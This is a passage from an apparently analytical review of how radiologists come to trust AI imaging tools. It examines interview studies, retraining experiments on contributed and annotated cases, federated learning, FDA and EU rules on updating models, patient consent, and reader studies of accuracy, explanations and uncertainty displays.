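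This may be a judgement about quality. Radiologists cannot easily inspect a model, but they can learn who has checked it and decide whether to believe that person. If involvement increases trust in this way, a radiologist who contributed nothing has as much reason to trust the tool as the colleague who labelled the cases, once everyone knows about the work.

Being personally involved can also help clinicians understand the tool or give them a sense of control or ownership. Colleagues who did none of the work would not get these benefits.

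The reason involvement builds trust greatly affects how many radiologists need to take part. Suppose a department has 40 radiologists. If involvement serves as a sign of quality, three of them could test a tool on local cases and present the results at a staff meeting. If trust grows only from personal experience, all 40 would have to contribute, and so would every radiologist hired later.

The ten radiologists named people with credentials, some of whom they might never meet, which fits the idea of a sign of quality better. For *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues (2026) held discussion groups with radiologists and with women of screening age. One patient reasoned similarly. She would trust AI to take measurements if it had learned from large, experienced clinics, and she wanted to know the background of the radiologist who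 corrected it.

Comparing the seven interviewees who had worked on algorithms with the other eleven could have helped show whether personal involvement affects trust in AI, but Chupetlovska and colleagues report their counts only for all 18 together. Even a clear difference might only reflect who volunteers for such work.

A study in Serbia offers some evidence that personal experience with a tool matters to radiologists' trust. Jovanović and colleagues spoke to nine specialists at a mammography workshop and, separately, seven radiologists in training. These radiologists said that before trusting AI they would need scientific validation, an assessment by an independent body and personal testing "through thousands and thousands of mammograms". Even then, they would put their own opinion first. They also worried that the body assessing the tool might be corrupt, which would be a good reason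 to want to test it themselves.

Personally testing a tool differs from contributing data to it because testing doesn't change the tool. In both groups, a few people, usually fewer than a third of those present, did most of the talking, so the list of requirements may reflect the views of four or five radiologists.

A Swedish interviewee came closer to asking for hands-on involvement. For *Trust and stakeholder perspectives on the implementation of AI tools*, Bergquist, Rolandsson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people at a large university hospital and its partner organisations, including doctors, technical staff and managers. One said that the radiologist "must train jointly with the AI". This person had noticed that seeing the AI call an exam normal biased their own reading, and that overcoming the bias took extra effort. Joint training would aim to teach how radiologists and AI work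 in combination, and it might well make a radiologist more suspicious of the tool when suspicion is justified. That would improve calibration even if a questionnaire recorded a fall in trust.

Contributing data might also teach radiologists how the technology works. *Implementation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications in radiology*, an earlier Dutch interview study, reports that some radiologists doubted the quality and safety of AI applications, partly because they lacked technical understanding, and so avoided or abandoned them. Labelling a few hundred scans could reduce such doubts by showing radiologists what a model learns from, though a short course might do the same with less effort.

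### Why similar patients matter

Nine of the 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich wanted to know which patients a tool was trained on. Three mentioned the quality of the training data, and three mentioned the number of cases, generally preferring more. The radiologists expected a tool to work better if its training patients resembled their own or came from the same healthcare setting, because the patients' ages and backgrounds, the frequency of disease and the way staff take images would be closer to those in the training data.

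This expectation is reasonable because a model learns which patterns in its training images went with disease. If a hospital has a different scanner or uses different settings, healthy tissue may look unlike anything in those images, and the model may misread it. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) cites a review of the American patient groups that developers had used to train image-reading and similar algorithms. Most of these groups came from California, Massachusetts and New York.

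People in other countries make the same point about testing. Interviewees in the study by Bergquist and colleagues believed that a tool must work despite differences between scanners, even scanners from the same manufacturer. "We cannot just buy them and trust them," one said. *A stakeholder analysis to prepare for real-world evaluation* found that moderate supporters of AI in breast screening wanted to see how it performed in the Scottish screening service before backing it strongly.

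These interviews don't show that radiologists want to contribute data. A hospital in Zurich could satisfy its radiologists with a tool trained on similar patients in Basel, or with a local test showing that a tool trained in California works well enough. The hospital would need to supply its own cases for training only if the tool did poorly in that test and someone had to change the model.

Even then, more cases will not fix every fault. Goh and colleagues followed up their Singapore survey by interviewing ten radiologists who had used AI to read mammograms. One complained, as radiologists had in the surveys, that the AI flagged the after-effects of treatment as abnormal. Retraining on suitable cases might reduce that problem. Another said that the AI could not compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones. If the software accepts only the current exam, extra cases will not teach it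 to use previous ones, and the developers would have to redesign it. A radiologist who supplied cases hoping to fix that fault would see no improvement, and might conclude that nobody had listened.

### How trust passes between colleagues

Chupetlovska et al. interviewed 18 radiologists, and ten said their colleagues' opinions influenced their trust in AI, especially good experiences reported by people they knew or respected. *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* uses two terms from theories of technology adoption: "social influence" for the effect of people who matter to the user, and "subjective norms" for the pressure a user feels to adopt something. The radiologists seem to have been describing advice more than pressure.

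It is sensible to take advice from a colleague who has used a tool on 500 exams if you have never used it. But with second-hand opinions, it is easy to count the same experience more than once. Suppose one radiologist labels cases for a tool, likes the result and persuades two others, who have barely tried it. A fourth who asks around will hear three recommendations, all based on one person's experience.

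In this way, one radiologist's experience can also become a sign of quality for others. If that radiologist recommends the tool because labelling revealed its weak points, and tells colleagues what they are, the whole department can use it more carefully. If the recommendation comes from pride in helping to build the tool, colleagues will trust it more without knowing more about it. In an interview, they could describe either recommendation as "my colleague worked on it and says it's good".

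Some of the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed had heard of or used an arrangement that makes the first outcome more likely. Radiologists flag incorrect or interesting results, and a local lead has time set aside to review them, teach all the users what may be causing the errors and pass the information to the vendor. Users then hear about failures as well as praise, and those who have never flagged a case can benefit.

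### Asking busy people for corrections

Chow and colleagues studied monitoring, which means checking that a tool still performs well after a hospital has installed it. Between April and June 2024 they interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States. Ten of the 16 were not yet monitoring any AI, largely because their projects were still in early validation. Monitoring usually meant going back and comparing the AI's results with the radiologists' reports by hand.

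Several departments had set up ways for radiologists to report errors, such as a folder in the image archive, a QR code that opened a form, or an on-screen button for agreeing or disagreeing with the result. Getting everyone to use them was difficult, as some people were motivated and others had no time. One interviewee said that AI is sold as a way to reduce radiologists' workload, and that asking them to click a button every time defeats the purpose. Another said that "you often click the errors rather than the normals".

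Reporting errors more often than correct results can make a tool look much less accurate than it is. If a tool is right on 950 of 1,000 exams, and radiologists report half of its 50 errors but only one in 50 of its correct results, the department will collect 25 errors and 19 correct results. More than half of the reports will describe errors, even though the tool is 95% accurate. The reports may still help a developer find faults to fix, but a radiologist who reads them will get too low an opinion of the tool.

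One radiologist had found that colleagues gave more feedback when they heard what had come of it, and otherwise went back to their old routine. This supports part of the proposal, since it suggests that contributors want to see a result. But it is evidence about willingness to keep contributing, not trust in the tool, and hearing that someone had looked into an error might be enough to keep them contributing even if the model stayed the same. Another interviewee said that the vendor had set up no way to send feedback at all and had offered no suggestions for monitoring.

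Two of the 16 radiologists thought that hospitals giving vendors valuable performance data should get something in return, such as payment, a discount or paid research time. One had done monitoring work without being paid or having the hours recognised. These comments, and those of the six interviewees in Amsterdam and Zurich who raised data governance or ownership, suggest that a badly run contribution scheme could make radiologists trust the company less, whatever its effect on the model.

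Chow was working for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the 16 interviewees professionally. This may have made them more candid about the technology, but perhaps less so about the companies that sell it.

Bergquist and colleagues add a problem that arises when contributions do change a tool. They sorted 265 passages about trust into four themes: reliability, transparency, quality checks, and compatibility with the organisation's other systems and practices. Compatibility was the largest theme, with 81 passages, and included the hospital's control over its data. They point out that a system that keeps learning from new data may gradually change its results, and that the hospital must make sure biased data are not the cause. An updated tool may also have new weaknesses, so a radiologist who knew from long use when to overrule the old version would have to learn this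 again for the new one.

The interviews also suggest that physicians need less trust in a tool when they can check its output by eye, such as an outline of an organ or a lesion. If so, contributing data to an outlining tool could make it more accurate and save time on corrections but do little for trust, because radiologists can already check the outlines themselves.

### What radiologists say and what they do

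Interviews can reveal people's reasons, but people do not always act on the reasons they give. Most of the people Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed insisted on human oversight, but the researchers doubt that radiologists will always maintain it under a heavy workload, because time pressure may lead them to check more superficially, particularly when a tool seems reliable.

Radiologists can also act on output they do not trust. One of Goh and colleagues' Singapore interviewees reported feeling obliged to investigate further whenever AI flagged a mammogram that had looked normal. Someone who saw only the extra investigations might think they showed trust in the tool.

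Researchers can get closer to actual behaviour by observing radiologists in the reading room. In earlier fieldwork, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three departments of a major US hospital where radiologists used AI to help diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and assess the maturity of children's bones. Their paper, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, is about how professionals deal with opacity, meaning they cannot see how the AI reached its result. Engagement differs from trust. A radiologist who accepts an AI result at a glance may trust it more, but engage with it less, than one who spends five minutes working out why they disagree with it.

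Interviewees also can't reliably say what caused their trust. A radiologist may credit a colleague's testing when the tool's speed influenced them more. Interviews held before and during a hospital's rollout can show people changing their minds, but the software, staff and workload may change over the same months, so the cause may still be unclear.

Computer records can measure changes in radiologists' behavior that interviews cannot, but they don't explain why those changes happen. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans read by nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases that the AI flagged as positive at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, the alerts may have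 become more accurate, or the radiologists may have started checking them less carefully. Interviewing some of the radiologists would have been a good way to start finding out why.

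## Retraining studies on whether contributed cases improve a tool

Many of the radiologists interviewed in Amsterdam and Zurich expected a tool to work better if its training patients resembled their own. Researchers can test this by measuring a model's accuracy before and after retraining it on new cases. The results so far are mixed. A children's hospital in England may have improved a fracture detector by retraining it on the hospital's own X-rays, but the detector still performed poorly. A Japanese team found that the same scans could make a lung nodule detector better or worse, depending on which radiologist had marked them. Even when retraining clearly improves a model, the people who contributed cases may never benefit, because most approved tools run on a fixed model that only the manufacturer can replace.

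### The path of a contributed case

A scan goes through several stages before it can change what a radiologist sees on screen. The hospital removes the patient's name and other identifying details, and someone annotates the images. The developer retrains the model on the annotated cases and tests the new version on cases it wasn't trained on. If the new version does well enough, the developer gets any required approval and releases it.

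*Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse* (Evans, Chanian and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually full figures for the early stages of a retraining project. The Sheffield team worked with BoneView, a commercial fracture detector made by Gleamer. They collected 3,816 X-ray studies of young children from investigations of suspected abuse and excluded 47 for reasons such as poor image quality or a genetic bone disease. Of the rest, 1,227 showed fractures. A third-year medical student drew boxes around the fractures and an experienced consultant checked them, but they had finished only 329 of these studies when the team retrained the model. The team added an equal number of studies without fractures, then used 526 studies for training and 132 for testing. Only about 14% of the usable studies had therefore influenced the model.

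Using a medical student for this work is not unusual. According to *Radiologists in the loop*, small companies that could not afford to have radiologists label the images sometimes used trained coders instead and asked radiologists only to check the labels.

The 132 test studies helped to measure the model but could not improve it, and the same is true of any radiologist's cases that end up in a test set. If the developer had also trained on the test studies, a good score might have meant only that the model had memorised the answers.

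Even after a developer retrains a tool on contributed cases, the new version may also never reach hospitals, because the developer may drop it if it tests badly or keep it for research. Evans and colleagues retrained a single model inspired by BoneView, whereas the product combines several models, so their study did not change the software that hospitals use.

If a company collects radiologists' everyday corrections at all, they usually stay in a database until the tool is retrained. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* gives examples of what can trigger retraining: a set amount of new data, a change in the kind of data coming in, a fall in performance, or a fixed weekly or monthly schedule.

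### Retraining on one hospital's cases

Local cases should help most where a hospital differs from the places that supplied the original training data. The obvious difference in Sheffield was age, since Gleamer had few images of children under two and half of the Sheffield patients were six months old or younger. In a first test on 16 children, BoneView found only 8 of 28 classic metaphyseal fractures, small breaks near the ends of the long bones that are typical of abuse.

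The table gives the single model's scores before and after retraining, with the range of uncertainty in brackets. AUC (area under the curve) summarises how well a model separates exams with a disease from exams without it. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing normally scores 0.5. The scores are low partly because a study with fractures counted as correct only if the model found every fracture.

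| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, all fractures | 0.46 (0.38–0.57) | 0.55 (0.48–0.66) |
| Sensitivity, all fractures | 44% (35–58%) | 52% (43–64%) |
| Specificity, all fractures | 61% (52–71%) | 67% (58–78%) |
| AUC, rib fractures | 0.29 (0.19–0.42) | 0.56 (0.42–0.73) |
| Sensitivity, rib fractures | 8% (0–24%) | 23% (0–49%) |
| Specificity, rib fractures | 76% (69–82%) | 76% (71–83%) |

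After retraining, the model got about five more of the test set's roughly 66 fracture studies right, and about four more of its roughly 66 normal ones. This overall gain could be chance, because it comes from so few cases, the ranges overlap, and the team reported no significance test. The gain for rib fractures is harder to dismiss, because the AUC nearly doubled and BoneView's training had concentrated on the limbs. Even so, the retrained model missed at least one fracture in about three-quarters of the studies that showed broken ribs.

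Two features of the research may make the gain look larger than it was. The team divided the data by X-ray study rather than by child, so a child's first X-rays could be in the training set and the follow-up X-rays in the test set. Gleamer also did the statistical analysis itself and did not share the raw data, which it considered confidential. Evans and colleagues expect better results when they have annotated the remaining X-ray studies. That is plausible, since they have used only about a quarter of those with fractures, but the model still needs to improve a lot.

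A hospital can also use its own cases to decide whether a tool needs retraining. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a Swedish radiologist described a review of between 100 and 1,000 local cases before the hospital introduced its AI system. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (Awais and Rehman, 2026) suggests that hospitals keep a performance profile for their tools, similar to an antibiogram, a chart that shows which antibiotics work against the bacteria in a particular hospital. Local validation like this doesn't change the model, so it needs no new approval.

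### Federated learning

One hospital may not have enough cases to improve a model, especially for a rare condition. Evans and colleagues hope to bring in other hospitals, but pooling images gives more organisations copies of patients' data. Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without pooling images. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital, and each trains it on its own computers. The hospitals send back only the changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The coordinator averages these changes, usually counting larger hospitals more heavily, and sends out the new model for another round.

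Suppose one hospital has 9,000 cases and another has 1,000. Training at the large hospital raises one of the model's weights by 0.10, and training at the small one lowers it by 0.20. Averaging these changes in proportion to the number of cases gives 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.07. The small hospital therefore receives a model in which that weight has risen, although training on its own cases lowered it.

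That may still be worthwhile for the small hospital, because the shared model is trained on far more patients than its staff could label. A large hospital with plenty of cases has less to gain. A hospital with unusual patients or an unusual scanner might do better with a model trained only on its own data, and it can find out by testing both models on local cases kept out of the training.

Federated learning reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it, since an attacker can sometimes work out details of the training data from the model's weights. It also doesn't improve the labels. Each hospital still has to annotate its own cases, and a coordinator who can't see the images will struggle to tell why one hospital's labels differ from another's.

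### The same scans marked by twelve radiologists

In *Performance changes due to differences among annotating radiologists for training data*, Nomura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024) measured how much the annotator matters by having different radiologists mark the same scans. They used two detectors, one for lung nodules on CT and one for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain MR scans. For each detector, they had 300 cases from their own institution and used 50 to train the first version, two batches of 75 for retraining and 100 for testing.

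Twelve radiologists worked on each task. They marked the first batch unaided, then revised their marks after seeing the detector's suggestions. The team retrained a separate version of the detector on each radiologist's marks. Each radiologist then marked the second batch using their own version, and the team retrained again. Each version's score was its average sensitivity at seven fixed false-alarm rates, from one per eight cases to eight per case.

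Many versions improved as they received more data, but for four of the 12 radiologists, retraining left the nodule detector worse than at the start. This happened with three of the five board-certified radiologists and one of the seven trainees. These numbers are too small to show that senior radiologists make worse annotators, but they give no reason to think that senior radiologists' labels are more reliable for retraining. *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, a study of surgical images, reported a similar pattern. About 72–73% of the outlines drawn by two senior surgeons closely matched the reference, compared with 77% and 84% for two junior urologists.

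One possible remedy is to combine several people's marks. Nomura and colleagues tried three ways: keeping a lesion only if two radiologists had both marked it, keeping it if either had, and having a third radiologist confirm what either of the first two had marked. For nodules, the combined marks tended to produce a better detector than one person's marks, though the difference could be due to chance. For aneurysms, they produced a significantly worse detector, statistically, both for all 12 radiologists and for the trainees alone.

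Missed aneurysms may be part of the reason. In the team's earlier work, radiologists found 77.4% of lung nodules but only 64% of aneurysms. If two radiologists each find 64% and their misses are unrelated, a rule that requires both to agree keeps only 41% of the aneurysms, and the other 59% are treated as normal in the training data. Accepting a mark from either radiologist would keep 87%. But that rule did not do significantly better, so missed aneurysms can't be the whole explanation. Accepting either radiologist's marks may have let in too many false ones.

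One annotator would probably affect a commercial product much less than the study suggests. The first batch more than doubled the detectors' training data, whereas 75 new cases would hardly change a model trained on 100,000. The test labels came from a small group of experienced radiologists, so an annotator who disagreed with them would appear to harm the detector even when the annotator was right. But a practice that fine-tunes a model on its own cases, as Siddiqui recommends, is more like the Japanese team, because a few people's labeling habits can dominate a small dataset.

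### Why expert labels disagree

Developers call the labels they treat as correct the "ground truth". In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers, mostly radiologists, at a large US hospital for 11 months in 2019 as they examined the labels behind five AI tools they were considering. The tools had impressive published scores, including an AUC of 0.989 for software that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. None of the five met expectations when the hospital tried them on its own cases. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it".

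The managers first asked whether the people who labelled the data were qualified enough, then came to doubt whether even the best-qualified people could supply a correct answer. A biopsy or years of follow-up can usually settle whether a patient had breast cancer, but there is no such check for the age of a bone or the exact edge of a brain tumour. Radiologists also learn different methods. For bone age, some compare an X-ray of a child's hand with one atlas and some with another, and both answers are acceptable.

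Labelling also leaves out much of what radiologists normally do. For the mammography tool, the readers looked only at the current images, to make the comparison with the AI fair. In practice radiologists also look at earlier mammograms, and the profession would regard skipping them as malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish the answer recorded in a label, which they call "know-what", from the "know-how" experts use to reach it. Radiologists who contribute labels pass on very little of their know-how.

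*Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out that radiologists are comfortable with a verdict such as "probably normal", which is difficult to turn into a training label. For *Zones of (un)certainty*, Luitse and Blanke (2026) interviewed 12 people who annotate medical data at two Dutch university hospitals. One explained that on a heart CT, calcium can look different if the viewer moves 3 millimetres to either side. The annotators consulted colleagues, protocols or AI suggestions until they were sure enough to choose a single label. The finished dataset may not show which labels were obvious and which they chose after long hesitation.

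Disagreement between radiologists also makes it hard to tell whether a tool has improved. For *AI-Generated Annotations Dataset for Diverse Cancer Radiology Collections*, two radiologists reviewed an AI model's markings of lung nodules on the same 47 cases. The model's sensitivity was 26% when measured against one radiologist's corrections and 37% against the other's. A hospital that relied on the first radiologist before retraining and the second afterwards could report a gain of 11 percentage points even if retraining had no effect.

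The managers in the US hospital pursued three of the five AI tools further despite uncertain labels. For bone age and brain tumours, they reasoned that existing methods were uncertain too, and one manager thought almost anything would improve on the current way of measuring tumours.

### Why approved tools do not learn from daily corrections

Manufacturers generally lock a tool's model once a regulator has authorised it (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*), although a tool could in principle retrain itself every night on that day's corrections. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI. According to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, the main safety reason for caution is that a tool that kept learning could come to differ from the version the FDA had reviewed. The Japanese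 results show that some radiologists would have made the nodule detector worse by correcting it, had it updated itself.

The FDA now offers a way to update a model without a new application each time. It finalised the policy in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes as long as it follows the agreed methods and the new version meets the agreed standards.

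Plans are optional, and they can cover retraining on new data. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the policy, agency staff gave the example of retraining a tool on the same kind of images from the same kind of patients to improve its performance. A plan can cover updates at individual hospitals as well as updates for all users. The updates can be automatic, although the staff said that automatic updates add complexity and suggested clear limits on them. Under US rules, a tool could therefore learn from one hospital's corrections if the manufacturer plans for this in advance and tests the changes.

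The FDA also recommends that manufacturers explain how they will inform users of changes, for example through new instructions or a version history. That notice may be the only sign a radiologist gets that corrections they sent in months earlier had any effect.

One company has published the results of an update under such a plan. Its tool, Fibresolve, uses chest CT to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes company staff, compared the old and new versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and its specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Both differences could be due to chance, and the two versions gave the same result for 96.7%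 of patients.

The company made this update without any newly contributed cases. It trained an additional model on the original group of patients, adding their age, sex and lung capacity. It then had to show that the new version met the original accuracy targets and was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one, but not that it was better. Clinicians therefore shouldn't assume that an update has improved a tool just because it followed an authorised plan.

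European rules are less settled. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an update may count as a significant change that requires a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. The EU's AI Act exempts changes that the manufacturer defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The proposed reform would also add change control plans to the EU's medical device law. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has finalised principles for introducing such plans, so other countries may follow.

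### Who controls the data and what patients accept

The images, the annotations and the trained model may be under different people's control, so asking who "owns" contributed data can be misleading. A hospital can keep its original images and still have no say over a model that a company trained on copies of them. In the Sheffield project, the hospital's X-rays went onto Gleamer's annotation platform, and the retrained model was built on Gleamer's proprietary technology. A hospital's contract determines whether it gets a share of the profits, a discount or the improved tool. Radiologists who want their institution to keep control of its data would need to read that contract as well as ask where the images are stored.

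Contributions are also difficult to withdraw. A developer can delete an image from its training set, but the image still influences the model until the developer retrains the model without it.

Patients do not always get to decide whether developers use their scans. All the patients in the Japanese study had given written consent for research use of their images. The Sheffield project had a waiver of consent. Contacting everyone would have been hard, because the X-rays went back years and showed very young children in suspected abuse cases.

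Hayley Briody of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland and colleagues received 1,041 responses to a voluntary questionnaire for patients at a large radiology department. Silverberg reported in RSNA's conference newspaper in 2025 that 70.9% of respondents were willing to share anonymised images for AI training. They were more cautious about AI in their own care, and 54% wanted to be asked for written consent before it helped interpret their scans. Fewer than 10% thought posters or leaflets would be enough.

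Most respondents were white and Irish, and the questionnaire was only in English, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Patients might also be less willing to agree if they knew a particular company would sell the resulting tool. If people acted as they answered, a hospital that asked permission would lose almost three in ten of its cases. That would do little harm to a tool for a common task such as reading chest X-rays, provided the people who refused were much like those who agreed. If those who refused were mostly older, for example, the hospital would retrain its tool on a younger group than the patients it treats.

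## Reader studies of how accuracy, errors and explanations change trust

Even if retraining improves a tool, clinicians may not trust it or use it more. Researchers have tested parts of this step with reader studies, in which clinicians interpret test images with and without AI. In a South Korean experiment, readers accepted more suggestions from an accurate algorithm than from a less accurate one. Trust ratings are harder to predict. They fell among British and Irish radiographers whose accuracy had improved with the AI's help. They rose among physicians in China who saw warnings about possible errors, even though the AI performed no better.

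### How a reader study works

Researchers choose old exams that have a reference answer. Readers usually interpret each exam unaided, then see the AI's output and decide whether to change their answer. The researchers can record how accurate the readers were with and without AI, how often they changed their answers, and how they rated their trust in the AI.

These measures can easily give different results. A reader who trusts a tool completely will never change an answer because of it if they always reach the same answer before seeing its output. Another reader may rate the tool poorly and still follow it whenever a case is difficult.

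The readers in these experiments had contributed nothing to the tools they used. The sessions were also short, with between three and 120 exams per reader, which is enough to form a first impression but too few to form a habit. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked hospital radiologists and found that they responded to AI alerts quite differently by the second year. The experiments also didn't affect any patient's care, so the readers risked little by trusting the AI.

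### An accurate and a less accurate algorithm

The closest test of whether better performance raises acceptance comes from readings in 2021. In *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) asked 20 chest radiologists and 10 residents (radiologists in training) to read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. After a session without AI, the team split the readers into two equally skilled groups. Both groups then reread the X-rays, one with a more accurate algorithm and the other with a less accurate one. The readers did not know there were two algorithms.

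| Result | More accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' AUC without AI | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Readers' AUC with AI | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Readings changed to follow the AI | 224 of 334 (67%) | 229 of 386 (59%) |

Among readers with the better algorithm, sensitivity rose from 53% to 63% and specificity from 88% to 94%, according to Imaging Technology News (2023). The other group changed just as many readings but barely improved. They accepted 59% of their tool's suggestions, which looks more like misplaced trust than scepticism.

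In a news release from the RSNA, Chang Min Park, who led the research, attributed the difference in acceptance to trust in the AI. But readers may have judged each suggestion on its merits by looking at the X-ray again, whatever they thought of the software. In one case, a radiologist with 16 years' experience called an X-ray normal, then changed the reading after the accurate algorithm marked a 6.8-centimetre tumour overlapping the diaphragm.

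Suppose readers accept 75% of correct suggestions and 45% of wrong ones, whichever algorithm they use. If three-quarters of the more accurate algorithm's suggestions are correct and half of the other's are, readers will accept 67.5% of the first algorithm's suggestions overall and 60% of the second's. These rates are almost the same as the published ones, even though the example assumes equal trust in both algorithms. The team's analysis linked accurate readings both to correct suggestions and to the better algorithm, so general trust in the tool may also have played a part.

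Either explanation is enough to support the data-contribution proposal, since both imply that clinicians will use a better tool more. But each reader used only one algorithm, so nobody saw a tool improve. A retrained tool in a hospital has to overcome any bad reputation from its earlier version. Some experiments with the general public come closer to that situation. Park also concluded that AI helps radiologists only when it performs at least as well as they do. By that standard, retraining that turns a poor tool into a mediocre one might bring no benefit that radiologists could notice.

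Morton (2023), in *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, also reports that readers' attitudes to AI and experience of using it did not significantly affect their performance with it. Favourable attitudes in surveys may therefore be a poor guide to how well someone will work with a particular tool. One of the researchers worked for Lunit, which sells chest X-ray AI, but the company had no obvious reason to prefer one result in the comparison between two algorithms.

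### When trust falls after people meet a tool

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports an online test of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Most worked or studied in the UK or Ireland. In about 15 minutes, each participant judged three X-ray exams of the hand or arm. They judged the images first unaided, then with a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

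Participants rated their trust from 0 (none) to 5 (absolute). Between the first and final ratings, the average fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Ten students and six radiographers dropped out before the final rating. Losing the most trusting participants would have lowered the average without anyone changing their mind, but not by this much. Even if all ten missing students had started at 5, the other 44 would have averaged about 3.9 at the start, well above their final 3.4. By the same calculation, the average among the remaining radiographers would have fallen from 3.7 to 3.2. Rainey and colleagues reported the averages without a significance test.

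The AI's lower rating was justified. The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 exams. Calling every exam normal would have been right just as often, since 12 were normal. One of the AI's wrong diagnoses had a stated confidence of 99.3%.

Yet participants' accuracy rose from 52% without AI to 61% after they saw its diagnosis. They gained about 13 percentage points when the AI was right and lost about 5 when it was wrong, though students lost nearly 10. Starting accuracy was low partly because many people took part on their phones and could not go back to earlier images until the end of an exam. Trust fell while performance improved, so a fall in trust does not by itself show that a tool has failed to help its users.

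The researchers never told participants the correct answers, so participants had to judge the AI mainly by whether it agreed with them. The same team had studied agreement more closely in an earlier experiment with 12 reporting radiographers, who have extra training to write diagnoses. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, found that trust was higher when participants agreed with the AI, especially with its heat map. The correlation between trust and agreement was 0.5 to 0.6 for the heat map and 0.3 to 0.4 for the diagnosis. Participants rarely said they would change their own diagnosis because of the AI.

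A tool retrained on the labels a radiologist contributed will probably agree with that radiologist more often. If radiologists trust a tool more when it agrees with them, their trust will rise even if the tool has only learned to repeat their mistakes. Nomura and colleagues created personal versions of a lung nodule detector in this way, and four of the twelve were worse than the original.

### Understanding a tool without trusting it more

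A Dutch experiment gives some reason to doubt that labelling cases would also raise trust by teaching clinicians how a tool works. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), 20 physicians, mostly radiologists, from seven hospitals assessed lung nodules on CT with software that marked nodules and estimated whether they were cancerous.

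Before using the software, the physicians went through a tutorial with three example scans that showed obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. Half of them also answered questions and received feedback on their answers. The physicians' average score on an 11-question test about what the software could do rose from 5.7 to 8.6. Their trust, averaged over 12 statements such as "This model is trustworthy", did not change significantly. The tutorial with questions worked no better than the one without.

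The study had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest change in trust. The tutorial could also have improved understanding without changing trust, because a good tutorial teaches weaknesses as well as strengths. Assessing seven more scans with the software did not further improve the physicians' understanding. People may learn little about a tool's limits from using it if nobody explains them, and the same could be true of labelling cases for it.

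Half of the physicians also saw an explanation beside each estimate, giving the nodule's size, density, edges and location. Trust fell significantly only in this group. Some physicians had noticed that the software gave different estimates for nodules that looked alike. Ewals and colleagues think the loss of trust may have been appropriate, since the model could well be inconsistent.

However, two expert radiologists had written those descriptions, which the participants believed came from the AI. The mismatch between descriptions and estimates may therefore reveal little about how the model worked. It does show that an explanation gives people something to check, and that they may trust a tool less when the check fails.

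In 140 assessments, the physicians changed the number of nodules 27 times, the estimated chance of cancer 32 times and the follow-up advice 12 times. Their confidence in the follow-up advice rose in 22 assessments, but the number with correct advice rose only from 94 to 100. Most changes reflected greater suspicion, such as adding a nodule. This was less risky than it would be in a clinic, because all seven patients had lung cancer. Among patients whose nodules are mostly harmless, the same reaction could lead to unnecessary scans.

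### Showing where a tool may be wrong

Developers can also try to help users by showing how uncertain the model is. Duan, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), using software that outlines infected areas on spinal MRI scans. They ran the model repeatedly, switching off random parts of it each time, and coloured the areas where the results varied most. On scans with low uncertainty, about 2% of the pixels were wrong, compared with 18% on scans with high uncertainty.

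Nine physicians each judged 30 cases, half with a coloured map and half without. With the map, their average trust was 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2, and they took about 39 seconds per case instead of 45. They also rated the outlines' quality higher with the map, 3.7 instead of 3.4, although the same model had drawn all the outlines and the team had assigned the cases at random. Part of the rise in trust may therefore have come from a better impression of the whole display.

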